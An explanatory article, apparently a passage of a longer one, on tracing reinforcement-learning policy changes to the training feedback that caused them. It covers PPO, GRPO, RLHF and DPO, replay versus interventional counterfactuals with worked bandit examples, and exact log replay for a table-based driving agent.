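# Explainable reinforcement learning: attributing a policy change to the feedback that caused it

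## What does it mean to trace a change in a policy to the feedback behind it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives feedback on how that went, and changes the way it acts. Explainable reinforcement learning studies why agents behave as they do. One branch uses the training history to try to identify which reward, penalty or human judgement caused a change in an agent's behaviour.

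*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) introduces the problem with a driving simulator case that shows the kind of answer people want. As the agent approaches a junction, it brakes and steers left instead of driving straight on, because in training episode 435 driving straight on from the same situation took the car off the road. Without that one event in the training log, the agent would prefer to go straight. Such a precise answer is possible because this agent keeps its preferences in a lookup table. Most agents today are neural networks, and the same question is much harder to answer for them.

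### How feedback changes a policy

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setting. The agent observes a situation (the state), picks an action, and may receive a number (the reward). An action could be braking, for a driving agent, or the next word, for a language model. The agent learns a policy, the rule for choosing its next action, and training aims for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

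Training usually alternates between two phases, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe. First the current policy acts for a while and the system logs what happens. One logged stretch of behaviour, such as a game episode or a language model's answer, is a rollout. Then the training algorithm uses the log to adjust the network's parameters, and the adjusted policy produces the next log. (So feedback also alters what data the agent later collects, which complicates everything that follows.)

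The reward does not act on the policy directly. The algorithm first turns it into an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average in the same situation. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the total to expect from $s$ if the policy chooses as it usually does. Suppose the policy collects 10 points on average from the junction onwards, and driving straight on leads to 7. Driving on then has an advantage of −3, and training makes it rarer, even though it earned a positive reward. Anyone who reads the raw rewards off a log can therefore get the direction of their effect wrong.

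### PPO, GRPO and training on preferences

Most of the work on tracing feedback concerns a handful of training schemes. The oldest of them is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The basic step, common to many algorithms, moves the parameters $\theta$ along the average of

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A$$

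over the logged actions, where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action and $\hat A$ is its estimated advantage. In words, each record pushes the probability of its own action up or down, in proportion to the advantage. PPO makes several passes over each batch of rollouts, which on its own tends to push the policy much too far. It therefore compares the new probability of each logged action with the old one, and once the ratio has moved more than a set margin (20%, say) in the direction the advantage favours, that record stops pushing. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any such limit. The advantages themselves come from a second network that predicts future reward, so some of what moves the policy is that network's guesswork.

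Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, drops the second network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group supplies the comparison:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with many more answers per prompt than PPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the prompt. This dependence complicates tracing. If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If we delete the correct answer and recompute, the other three have identical rewards, so their advantages are zero and none of them pushes the policy. Whether we credit the correct answer or the whole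 group is then a matter of convention.

No rule can supply the reward for much of what people want from a chatbot, so developers use human judgement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the usual method at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors, then had contractors rank the model's outputs. They used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the output a contractor would prefer, and then ran PPO with its score as the reward. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts, and the PPO stage used another 31,000 without human labels. The contractors' rankings therefore affect the policy indirectly, through the reward model's scores for answers that no contractor saw.

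*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, DPO, that trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, since the model generates nothing during training, but it uses the same kind of feedback, and its fixed data set removes one complication in tracing that feedback's effects.

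### Other explanations of the same behaviour

Explainable reinforcement learning covers much more than training history. Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that researchers do not agree on how to divide up the field.

One could ask which inputs influenced the agent's decision to brake. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) answers such questions with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features the agent observes, such as its speed or lane position, and each gets a share of the responsibility for the decision.

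One could also ask which part of the reward mattered. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes reward decomposition, in which the designer splits the reward into named components before training, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, and the agent's value estimates split in the same way. At a junction, for example, driving straight on might score well on progress and badly on the risk of leaving the road. A chart of the components would show that the risk outweighs the progress, but not what led the agent to estimate that the junction is risky.

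Tracing a policy change to the feedback behind it means asking how specific training examples influenced the policy. Cheng and colleagues call the answer a dataset-level explanation. The approaches can be combined. Milani and colleagues suggest finding the experiences that shaped each component's value estimate, which at the junction would mean finding the events behind the high estimate of risk. But a developer can use only the dataset-level explanation to decide what to remove from the training data or add to it.

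Attributing a policy change to feedback is different from temporal credit assignment, which Pignatelli and colleagues define as learning the influence of an action on an outcome. In episode 435, credit assignment would mean working out whether the car left the road because of the last decision or one made seconds earlier. The agent has to solve this problem during training, and its solution goes into the advantages. Attribution then means identifying which logged experiences, with the advantages they carried, changed the policy. Perfect credit assignment would identify the fatal decision in every crash, but not which of a thousand crashes had made the agent cautious.

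### Unit, target and leave-one-out effect

To make the question precise, one has to fix what gets the credit and what it gets credit for.

The attribution unit is the thing credited or blamed. It can be a single transition (one state, the action taken, the reward and the next state), a rollout, a prompt, a preference pair or a whole reward signal. Hu and colleagues use single records from the PPO log. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats each use of a record in a parameter update as a separate unit, since PPO may use the same record several times.

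The attribution target is the measured quantity whose change needs explaining. Hu and colleagues use both the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state and a proxy for the policy's expected total reward. For a language model, the target might be the share of answers that flatter the user.

The leave-one-out effect is then the value of the target after training with the unit, minus its value after training without it. (Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.)

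Suppose the policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and brakes at the junction with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta = 0$. One update adds a push from each of three records to $\theta$. Each push is the record's advantage times the gradient of the log-probability of the logged action, which is +0.5 for braking and −0.5 for driving on. The pushes sum to 2, so $\theta$ becomes 2 and the chance of braking rises from 50% to 88%. The table shows what happens if we drop one record and leave the other two advantages unchanged.

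| Record | Advantage | Push on $\theta$ | Chance of braking without it | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove on, left the road | −4 | +2.0 | 50% | +38 points |
| Drove on, crossed safely | +1 | −0.5 | 92% | −4 points |
| Braked, crossed safely | +1 | +0.5 | 82% | +6 points |

The road departure is the main cause. The penalty has a positive effect because the target is braking and the penalty was applied to the alternative.

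The effects sum to 40 points, though, and the policy moved by 38. Leave-one-out effects are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to it. The mismatch can be severe in larger models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) cites evidence that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

The result also depends on the target. If we ask only which action the agent prefers, neither safe crossing has any effect, because the agent prefers braking with or without it.

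### The cost of retraining

The obvious way to measure leave-one-out effects is to train once on all the data, then retrain once for each unit with that unit left out. With $n$ units this takes $n + 1$ runs, which require very little compute when there are only three records and one parameter.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The run occupied 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. Repeating it once for each rollout, with that rollout left out, would take the same GPUs about 120,000 years. Leaving out one question at a time instead, with all its rollouts, would take about 4,700 years, since there were roughly 208,000 questions.

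One run per unit may not be enough, because Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the random seed alone can significantly change an example's influence. A careful experimenter would repeat each run with several seeds and average the results.

Retraining becomes practical when there are few units to test. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language and compared training with and without it. The reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance. This is a leave-one-out experiment in which the unit is an entire reward signal, and it takes one extra run per signal. It cannot trace a change to a particular answer, prompt or human judgement.

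For units that small, researchers mostly fall back on influence scores, which estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining, usually from the gradients of a completed run.

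## What would have happened without that feedback, and can the training log say?

The leave-one-out effect compares training with a piece of feedback to training without it. When the training data is a fixed collection, such as labelled photographs, training without an item means removing it and training on the rest. In reinforcement learning, it is much less clear what "the rest" is, because the policy gathered the later data itself. If it had missed one update, it would have acted differently and gathered different data.

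If we delete episode 435, in which the driving agent left the road, the log still contains later episodes driven by an agent that had learned from that crash. Without the crash, the agent might have kept driving straight on at the junction, left the road in episode 440 and learned to brake five episodes later. So whether episode 435 caused the braking depends on whether we keep the recorded later episodes or let the changed agent generate new ones.

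Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, defines both options formally and works out when they agree.

### Replay and intervention

Training runs in rounds, from 1 to $T$. In round $t$ the learner is in some state $\theta_t$ (its policy's parameters, say), has an interaction $z_t$ with its environment, and updates:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, z_t, w_t).$$

The weight $w_t$ is 1 in normal training. Setting it to 0 for one round means that the learner has the interaction but learns nothing from it. (The car still leaves the road in episode 435, so this removes the lesson and not the event.)

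Let $h$ be everything recorded up to and including the round in question, and $c$ one possible continuation, meaning all the interactions that follow. Let $F(c)$ be the attribution target after normal training on $h$ and then $c$, and $F^-(c)$ the target after training on the same interactions with the one update skipped. The replay counterfactual holds the continuation fixed, which gives the effect

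$$\Delta_{\text{replay}}(c) = F^-(c) - F(c).$$

The interventional counterfactual lets each learner gather its own later data. If $Q(c)$ is the probability that the normal learner meets continuation $c$ after $h$, and $Q^-(c)$ the probability that the changed learner does, the effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{int}} = \sum_c Q^-(c)\,F^-(c) - \sum_c Q(c)\,F(c).$$

Both formulas subtract the original value from the changed one, the reverse of the order used earlier for the leave-one-out effect. A negative number therefore means the update raised the target.

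The interventional effect holds the past fixed through the round in question and averages over what comes after. Rege chose this cut-off because fixing more would also hold the later data constant and reduce the question to replay, while fixing less would make it unclear which event is being studied.

Adding and subtracting $\sum_c Q(c)F^-(c)$ splits the interventional effect in two:

$$\Delta_{\text{int}} = \underbrace{\sum_c Q(c)\,\Delta_{\text{replay}}(c)}_{\text{expected replay effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \big[Q^-(c) - Q(c)\big]F^-(c)}_{\text{correction for the shift in later data}}.$$

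Rege's theorem is the version of the formula above for a very small change in the weight rather than complete removal. It uses derivatives instead of differences, and its correction uses the normal learner's $F$ instead of $F^-$.

The correction is zero if the learner has no effect on its later data, or if every continuation leads to the same final value. DPO is easier to handle because it meets the first condition. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so removing one pair doesn't change the others.

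### A two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, and it is about the smallest problem in which the two counterfactuals differ. The policy is a single number $p$, the probability of pulling arm 1. Rege's learner updates it by

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_t) + \eta\, w_t R_t\, g_t,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, $R_t$ is the reward (0 or 1) and $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $g_t$ is $1/p_t$ if the learner pulled arm 1, and $-1/(1-p_t)$ if it pulled arm 0. A reward makes the arm that earned it more likely, and the push is larger if the policy had thought the arm unlikely. A reward of zero changes nothing.

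Let $\eta = 1$ and $p$ start at 0.5. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, and arm 0 does so half the time. In round 1 the learner pulls arm 1, which raises the logit from 0 to $1/0.5 = 2$ and $p$ to 0.881. If we skip that update, $p$ stays at 0.5. One more round follows, with three possible outcomes.

| Round 2 | Chance, normal learner | Chance, changed learner | Final $p$, normal | Final $p$, changed | Replay effect |
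|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 88.1% | 50% | 0.958 | 0.881 | −0.078 |
| Arm 0 pays | 6.0% | 25% | 0.002 | 0.119 | +0.118 |
| Arm 0 pays nothing | 6.0% | 25% | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.381 |

In the first row, the normal learner enters round 2 with a logit of 2 and adds $1/0.881 = 1.135$. The new logit of 3.135 corresponds to a probability of 0.958. The changed learner enters with a logit of 0 and adds $1/0.5 = 2$, which gives a probability of 0.881.

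Weighting each final value by its own learner's chances gives an expected final $p$ of 0.897 with the round-1 update and 0.595 without it, so the interventional effect is −0.301. Weighting the replay effects by the normal learner's chances gives −0.068 + 0.007 − 0.023 = −0.084. The remaining −0.218 is the correction (the two parts sum to −0.302 rather than −0.301 because of rounding). Most of the first reward's effect on $p$ therefore came from getting the learner to pull arm 1 again.

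Suppose the training log matches the second row, where arm 0 gave a reward in round 2. Replay on that log gives +0.118, meaning that without the first reward, the policy would have ended up more inclined to choose arm 1. This effect has the wrong sign because it relies on a single log that had a 6% chance. Averaging over all the logs that might have followed round 1 changes it to −0.084, which has the right sign even though it still ignores new data. Including new data changes it to −0.301. An investigator with a single log can neither average over other logs nor account for new data, but only the second problem is specific to learners that gather their own data.

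The odd sign comes from dividing by the arm's probability. The normal learner had given arm 0 only a 12% chance, so a reward from it moved the logit down by 8.39. The changed learner gave the arms equal probability, so the same reward moved its logit down by only 2. Replay therefore means rerunning the learning rule on the recorded interactions and recomputing every push. If we kept the recorded push of −8.39, the replay effect on this log would be about −0.001, with the sign reversed again. Two investigators could both claim to have "replayed the log" and disagree on the direction of the effect.

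Removing the feedback completely is also a large change for a derivative-based method. In this bandit, extrapolating linearly to weight zero from the derivative of the interventional target at normal weight predicts an effect of −0.18, but the true effect is −0.30. An influence score would have this error even if it accounted perfectly for new data.

### When even the average has the wrong sign

Rege proves that the expected replay effect can also have the opposite sign to the interventional effect. In his example, $p$ starts at 0.25, and the learner pulls arm 1 and receives a reward. The first step size is $(\ln 3)/4$, which brings $p$ to 0.5. The second step size is above 1, arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 almost always does.

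His proof covers small changes in weight, but the reversal can also happen when an update is removed completely. For example, when the second step size is 2 and arm 0 gives a reward 99% of the time, skipping the first update raises the final $p$ by about 0.01 on average if we replay the second round, but lowers it by 0.23 if the changed learner plays its own second round.

The steps in this example are so large that the learner overshoots. Whichever arm pays in round 2, a learner that starts the round *less* inclined to arm 1 ends it slightly more inclined to arm 1, because of the division by the arm's probability. That is all replay can detect. But the final policy depends almost entirely on which arm the learner pulls in round 2, and skipping the first update halves the chance that it is arm 1. (Rege's informal explanation of the reversal has the first pull earning nothing, which cannot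 be right under this rule, since a zero reward causes no update at all.)

The disagreement shrinks with smaller steps. Rege shows that, if the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between the small-change versions of the two effects is of order $\eta^2$, while the effects are generally of order $\eta$. Repeating the first bandit with a step size of 0.1 gives an interventional effect of −0.049, of which expected replay accounts for −0.046. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the data-shift term added little in some robot-control experiments with PPO.

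The theorem is less useful for long training runs because its bound grows with the square of the number of rounds left. With $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, a step size of 0.01 and 100 rounds left, the bound on the gap in the final $p$ is about 62, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

### Why more replaying does not help

Rege shows that replaying more logs cannot, in general, recover the interventional effect, even with an ideal supply of them. He assumes the investigator knows the exact probability of every continuation under normal training, and the exact result of replaying the changed learner through each one, for every possible weight. He then constructs environments that match in all these respects but have different interventional effects.

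The construction has two rounds. The first round always goes the same way and leaves the learner in state 0, or in state −1 if the learner skips the update. The second round produces a 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and a 0 otherwise, where $\theta$ is the learner's state and $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment. The attribution target is the outcome of the second round.

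In normal training $\theta = 0$, so the second outcome has a 50% chance of being 1 whatever $\gamma$ is. Replay shows no effect either, because the recorded outcome fixes the target. But if the learner actually skips the update, the chance of a 1 falls to 12% when $\gamma = 2$, rises to 88% when $\gamma = -2$, and stays at 50% when $\gamma = 0$. The logs contain no information about $\gamma$, because the learner was always in state 0 in the second round.

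The theorem shows that replay misleads in some environments, but not that it does so in all of them. An investigator therefore needs to know something about how the environment responds to a changed learner, and must learn it from a source other than the replays.

### When logs are enough

Sometimes that knowledge is available. Suppose each interaction consists of a context $x$ (what the learner observes), an action $a$ and a reward $r$, and that its probability factors as

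$$D(x \mid \text{past})\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x)\;P(r \mid x, a, \text{past}).$$

Only the middle factor, the policy, involves the learner's state. Then the unknown factors $D$ and $P$ cancel when we compare the two learners' chances of producing the same continuation:

$$\frac{Q^-(c)}{Q(c)} = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta_s^-}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}.$$

An investigator who knows the learning rule and the action probabilities can compute this ratio, weight each recorded continuation by it, and average the changed learner's replayed results. Rege proves that this gives the interventional target if there is overlap, meaning that the normal learner had some chance of producing anything the changed learner might produce. The investigator must also be able to calculate the attribution target for the replayed policy.

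The bandit meets these conditions. Continuations with arm 1 get a weight of 0.5/0.881 = 0.57, and those with arm 0 get 0.5/0.119 = 4.19. The weighted average of the changed learner's final values is 0.595, exactly as before, and calculating it does not require running the changed learner.

However, this calculation uses the whole distribution of logs that could follow round 1, and a developer usually has only one log. A single log gives an estimate of 0.5 if round 2 brought a reward and 2.1 if it did not. The estimates average 0.595 over that distribution, but a probability cannot be 2.1.

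In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used the same kind of weighting on Bing's ad placement system. An ad had to clear a minimum score to appear above the search results. They multiplied that minimum by a random factor, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. From those logs they estimated how other minimums would have changed the number of ads, clicks and revenue. They also lowered the minimum by about 18% on a separate portion of traffic, and the measurements there closely matched the estimates.

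Deliberate randomness made this possible, but the uncertainty grew sharply for minimums outside the range they had explored. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes the extreme case, in which the logging system picks every action uniformly at random. If the logged events are also independent of one another, developers can use the log to evaluate a different learning algorithm without bias.

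Long sequences of decisions are much harder because the ratios multiply. Suppose each decision has two possible actions, and the original policy picks the first with probability 0.55 while the changed policy picks it with probability 0.50. After 100 decisions, the weighted average needs roughly 2.7 times as many logs as running the changed policy directly. After 1,000, it needs about 23,000 times as many. A language model can make 1,000 word choices in one answer. Bottou and colleagues handled extreme weights by discarding the records with those weights and bounding the resulting error, which works only if those records matter little.

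The method fails outright without overlap. If the original policy never took an action, no weight can make up for the missing record, so an agent that always takes its highest-rated action leaves a poor log for this method.

The other is an unknown route from the learner's state to its contexts or rewards. Rege uses a construction almost identical to the one with $\gamma$ to prove that the logs then no longer determine the answer. Such a route would exist if human raters graded more strictly because they had heard that the model had improved, or if users stayed away because of conversations outside the log. Users who react to answers recorded in the log are not a problem in principle, since $D$ and $P$ may depend on the recorded past.

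Bottou and colleagues excluded such reactions by asking how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They assigned individual page views to their experiment regardless of who the user was. This is reasonable for tuning ad placement over a few weeks, but those reactions may be much of what an investigator wants to know about a chatbot that keeps learning from its users.

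### Three choices that define the question

Rege argues that attribution methods often disagree because they are used to answer different questions. He classifies each question by its attribution unit, what happens to later data once that unit is removed, and its attribution target. The table applies this classification to the work already described.

| Work | Attribution unit | Later data | Attribution target |
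|---|---|---|---|
| Rege | The update from one interaction | Gathered afresh | Any measure of the final policy |
| Hu and colleagues | One record in the latest PPO log | Outside the question | One action's probability, or a proxy for total reward, around the current update |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in an update | Gathered afresh | A proxy for the final policy's total reward |
| Irfan and colleagues | One logged bad experience, or all of them | Kept as recorded | The agent's preferred action |
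| DeepSeek's test of its language reward | A whole reward signal | Gathered afresh | Readability and performance |

The "later data" entries describe the question, not necessarily the method. For example, Liu and colleagues define their effect with fresh data but also offer an estimate that takes less computation and leaves out the data shift.

Rege defines a family of questions in which the changed learner influences its data for the next $L$ rounds, after which the data follows its original distribution. Setting $L = 0$ gives expected replay, the largest possible $L$ gives the full interventional effect, and other values fall in between. This can help justify methods that look only a few rounds ahead, because their error is the sum of the contributions from the rounds they ignore. Bounding that sum still requires some knowledge of how sensitive the environment is to the learner.

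The kind of influence we choose to measure can matter as much as how accurately we measure it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested this in supervised training, where the data stays fixed. They used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate influences accurately. They ranked the training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step, and again by the effect of re-optimising the model after a tiny change in an example's weight. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

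The attribution target made a large difference too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that did not fit. Influence scores aimed at the model's answer identified the wrong answers with an average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the method. The same methods aimed at the model's explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13 on the same task. An auditor needs to know these choices to tell what a ranked list of "influential feedback" measures.

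### An account of this run, or a prediction about a rerun?

An auditor might want to know how a particular released model came to behave as it does, or whether the behaviour would go away if the developer dropped some feedback and trained again. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) draw this distinction for supervised training in *MAGIC*. The same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and data order are random, so most methods predict only how a new model would turn out on average. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix all the randomness and predict how the specific model would have changed. With 1% of the training examples removed at random, their predictions for an image classifier had a correlation of 0.96 with the true results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

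Even with the randomness fixed, "this run" can mean different things in reinforcement learning. One could keep the recorded data, which is replay, or keep the random numbers and let the changed policy act on them. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the bandit program draws a number between 0 and 1 and pulls arm 1 if the number is below $p$. Of the runs in which the normal learner pulled arm 1 in round 2, the changed learner would also pull arm 1 in 57% and switch to arm 0 in the rest. Keeping the random numbers also requires an environment that can be run again, which rules out human users.

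It is sensible to ask for replay when explaining a particular model, as long as the developer says that replay takes the later data as given. But replay can credit later events with effects that are partly due to earlier ones. On the most likely bandit log, where arm 1 is rewarded both times it is pulled, replay gives the first reward an effect of only −0.078. It takes the second pull of arm 1 as given, although the first reward had raised the chance of that pull from 50% to 88%. If an early reward for flattery led a chatbot to flatter more and collect more such rewards, replay would spread the blame over all of them and understate the effect of the first.

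Deciding whether to retrain requires knowing the interventional effect, so an auditor should prefer reruns to estimates from the log wherever reruns are feasible. Because everything before the feedback under study is held fixed, the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved just before it and train several copies with the update and several without. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so a copy branching off at step 10,000 would repeat less than 4% of the run. For feedback from the first few hundred steps, each copy would repeat nearly the full run.

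The auditor should also ask for the spread of the results. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a small supervised example in which removing one data point barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary far more between training runs. A ranking by average effect would place that point low. In the bandit, removing the first update lowers the average final $p$ from 0.897 to 0.595. It also raises the chance of ending up with a strong preference for the worse arm from 6% to 25%, which would matter more to someone worried about bad outcomes.

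## When can the effect of past experience be computed exactly?

A developer can compute the exact effect of removing an experience if the rest of the data stays fixed and rerunning the learning rule takes little compute. Small agents that keep their values in a table meet both conditions. Rerunning the learning rule for a neural network usually takes too much compute, so researchers have removed experiences in large groups, settled for simpler attribution targets, or redesigned the network to make removal easy.

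### Replaying the log of a driving agent

The agent that left the road in episode 435 learned by Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of the expected total reward $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and adjusts one entry after each decision:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ (0.98 for this agent) slightly discounts later rewards. If the decision ends the episode, the term with $\gamma$ disappears. The step size $\alpha$ is $n^{-0.6}$ for the $n$-th update of an entry, so each update closes a smaller fraction of the gap between the stored value and the new estimate than the one before.

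Irfan and colleagues logged every update with its step size, episode number and any safety event. Rerunning the log from the same initial table reproduces the trained table exactly. They call this replay FULL and compare it with two others that edit the "bad experiences", meaning all updates that involved a safety event. Leaving the road carries a 100-point penalty and ends the episode. Lesser hazards, such as putting a corner of the car into the oncoming lane, carry a 1-point penalty and don't end the episode.

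- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences altogether.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but takes the penalty out of the reward.

The difference matters because a crash lowers an action's value in two ways. The agent receives a penalty, and the episode ends, so the agent gets no further reward. NEUTRALIZE removes only the penalty.

In episode 435, the agent drove straight with the throttle down and left the road, and the value of that action fell from 41.65 to 32.53. These figures fit a single update with a step size of about 0.065. The difference between the old value and the outcome of roughly −100 is about 142, and 0.065 times that is about 9. The table shows how the final agent compares the two actions when only this experience is edited.

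| Replay | Lead of "left and brake" over "straight and throttle" |
|---|---|
| Crash and penalty kept | 6.14 |
| Crash kept, penalty removed | 0.48 |
| Crash removed | −1.49 |

The crash therefore shifts the preference by 7.63 points. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of them, about three-quarters, and the other 1.97 come mostly from the lost future reward. But removing the penalty alone would not have changed the decision.

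Irfan and colleagues also tried the replays on six small textbook problems. The results show that the effect of removing an experience depends on the values the table held beforehand. In CliffWalking, the agent has to walk along a cliff edge, and it falls off if it steps right from the starting square. Training gives that step a value of −109.17. SKIP leaves it at its initial value of 0, and the agent keeps walking off the cliff until time runs out. In FrozenLake, falling through a hole in the ice ends the game with a reward of 0, so NEUTRALIZE has no penalty to remove and changes nothing. SKIP still lowers the success rate from 11.0% to 7.5%.

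### Results on the road

The full driving task was a 232-metre loop in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four right turns, a parked car and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds the agent chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It trained in six stages, each starting from the previous stage's table. A rule-based teacher supplied demonstrations. Irfan and colleagues edited one stage at a time, which kept what the agent had learned in earlier stages. They tested each policy from 40 new starting positions. For the full task they edited only the last 1,200 episodes.

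| Stage | Bad experiences, share of updates | Goals, FULL | Goals, SKIP | Goals, NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starts, while the edited versions did not reach it from any. But in three of the six stages, neither edit made a real difference, even though bad experiences made up as much as a third of the updates.

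In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties harmed performance more than removing the whole experiences. Skipping an experience leaves the action's value unchanged, but an experience without its penalty still carries the ordinary reward for progress along the road, so training on it can raise the value of cutting across the oncoming lane. An experience with a negative reward can therefore be good for the agent's performance.

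The fall from 33 to 0 is hard to attribute entirely to the content of the bad experiences. The edits changed more than 75,000 updates at once, and Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. They also trained each stage only once, so the 40 starts test one table rather than the training method in general.

### Tracing single decisions

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues took cases where FULL reached the goal and an edited policy did not. From the edited policy's final ten decisions, they picked the last one where FULL would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that, when edited in the same way, changed FULL's action at that decision.

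This gave 47 distinct decisions. For each one, some group of experiences changed the agent's choice, and in 46 the agent switched to the action the failing policy had taken. The median group contained one experience. In 29 of the 46 groups, the experiences were earlier attempts at that action in the same state. In another 15, they came from the state that the action led to and had lowered the action's value through the $\max$ term.

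As a control, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, which never changed the decision. This is a weak test for a table, because most updates cannot affect the entry in question. Removing *ordinary* experiences of the alternative action was more informative. It changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases that had such experiences, so the decision did not always depend on the bad experiences alone.

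Near ties may also partly explain why the groups are small. On the full task, the median gap between the agent's two best actions was only 0.009. An entry's step size is still about 0.01 at its 2,000th update, so a 1-point penalty moves the value by about 0.01, enough to reverse a typical choice. Episode 435, with a lead of 6.14, is a much clearer case than most.

A final test checked whether the explained decisions affected the drive. The failing policy drove up to the decision, and then FULL took over. FULL reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs, and in none of the 9 once the explaining experiences were removed from its log. In the other six runs, FULL took over less than a second before the car left the road, too late to recover. The decisions can therefore affect the outcome, though only three runs show this. FULL had passed through the explained state on its own drive in only 38 of the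 140 underlying cases, which means many of the explanations concern situations it would normally have avoided.

### What exact replay leaves out

With exact replay, any difference between the original table and the edited one must come from the edit. This makes table-based agents a good reference for checking approximate methods. Replay also lets a developer change only the reward in a single experience, whereas ordinary leave-one-out removes the whole experience.

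However, the result is exact only for the replay counterfactual. Without the penalties, the agent would have explored differently and the teacher would have intervened at other moments, so the zero in the NEUTRALIZE column is not an estimate of what training without penalties would produce. Finding that out takes new training runs, even in a toy problem. Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs to estimate deletion effects in FrozenLake when later data could change.

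Tables also barely generalise. Each update changes one entry and affects others only when the agent later updates a state that leads to the changed one. In a neural network, all states share parameters, so a crash at one junction can change behaviour at another, and thousands of experiences can each contribute a little to a policy change. A single experience may therefore explain a change much less often than in a table.

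This agent generalises only by treating situations on the road as one state when they have the same readings. The readings are seven rounded measurements, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, so "the same situation" in an explanation may include physically different ones.

### Removing data from a fixed collection

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and never acts during training, so Rege's two effects, replay and interventional, are the same. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation retraining requires.

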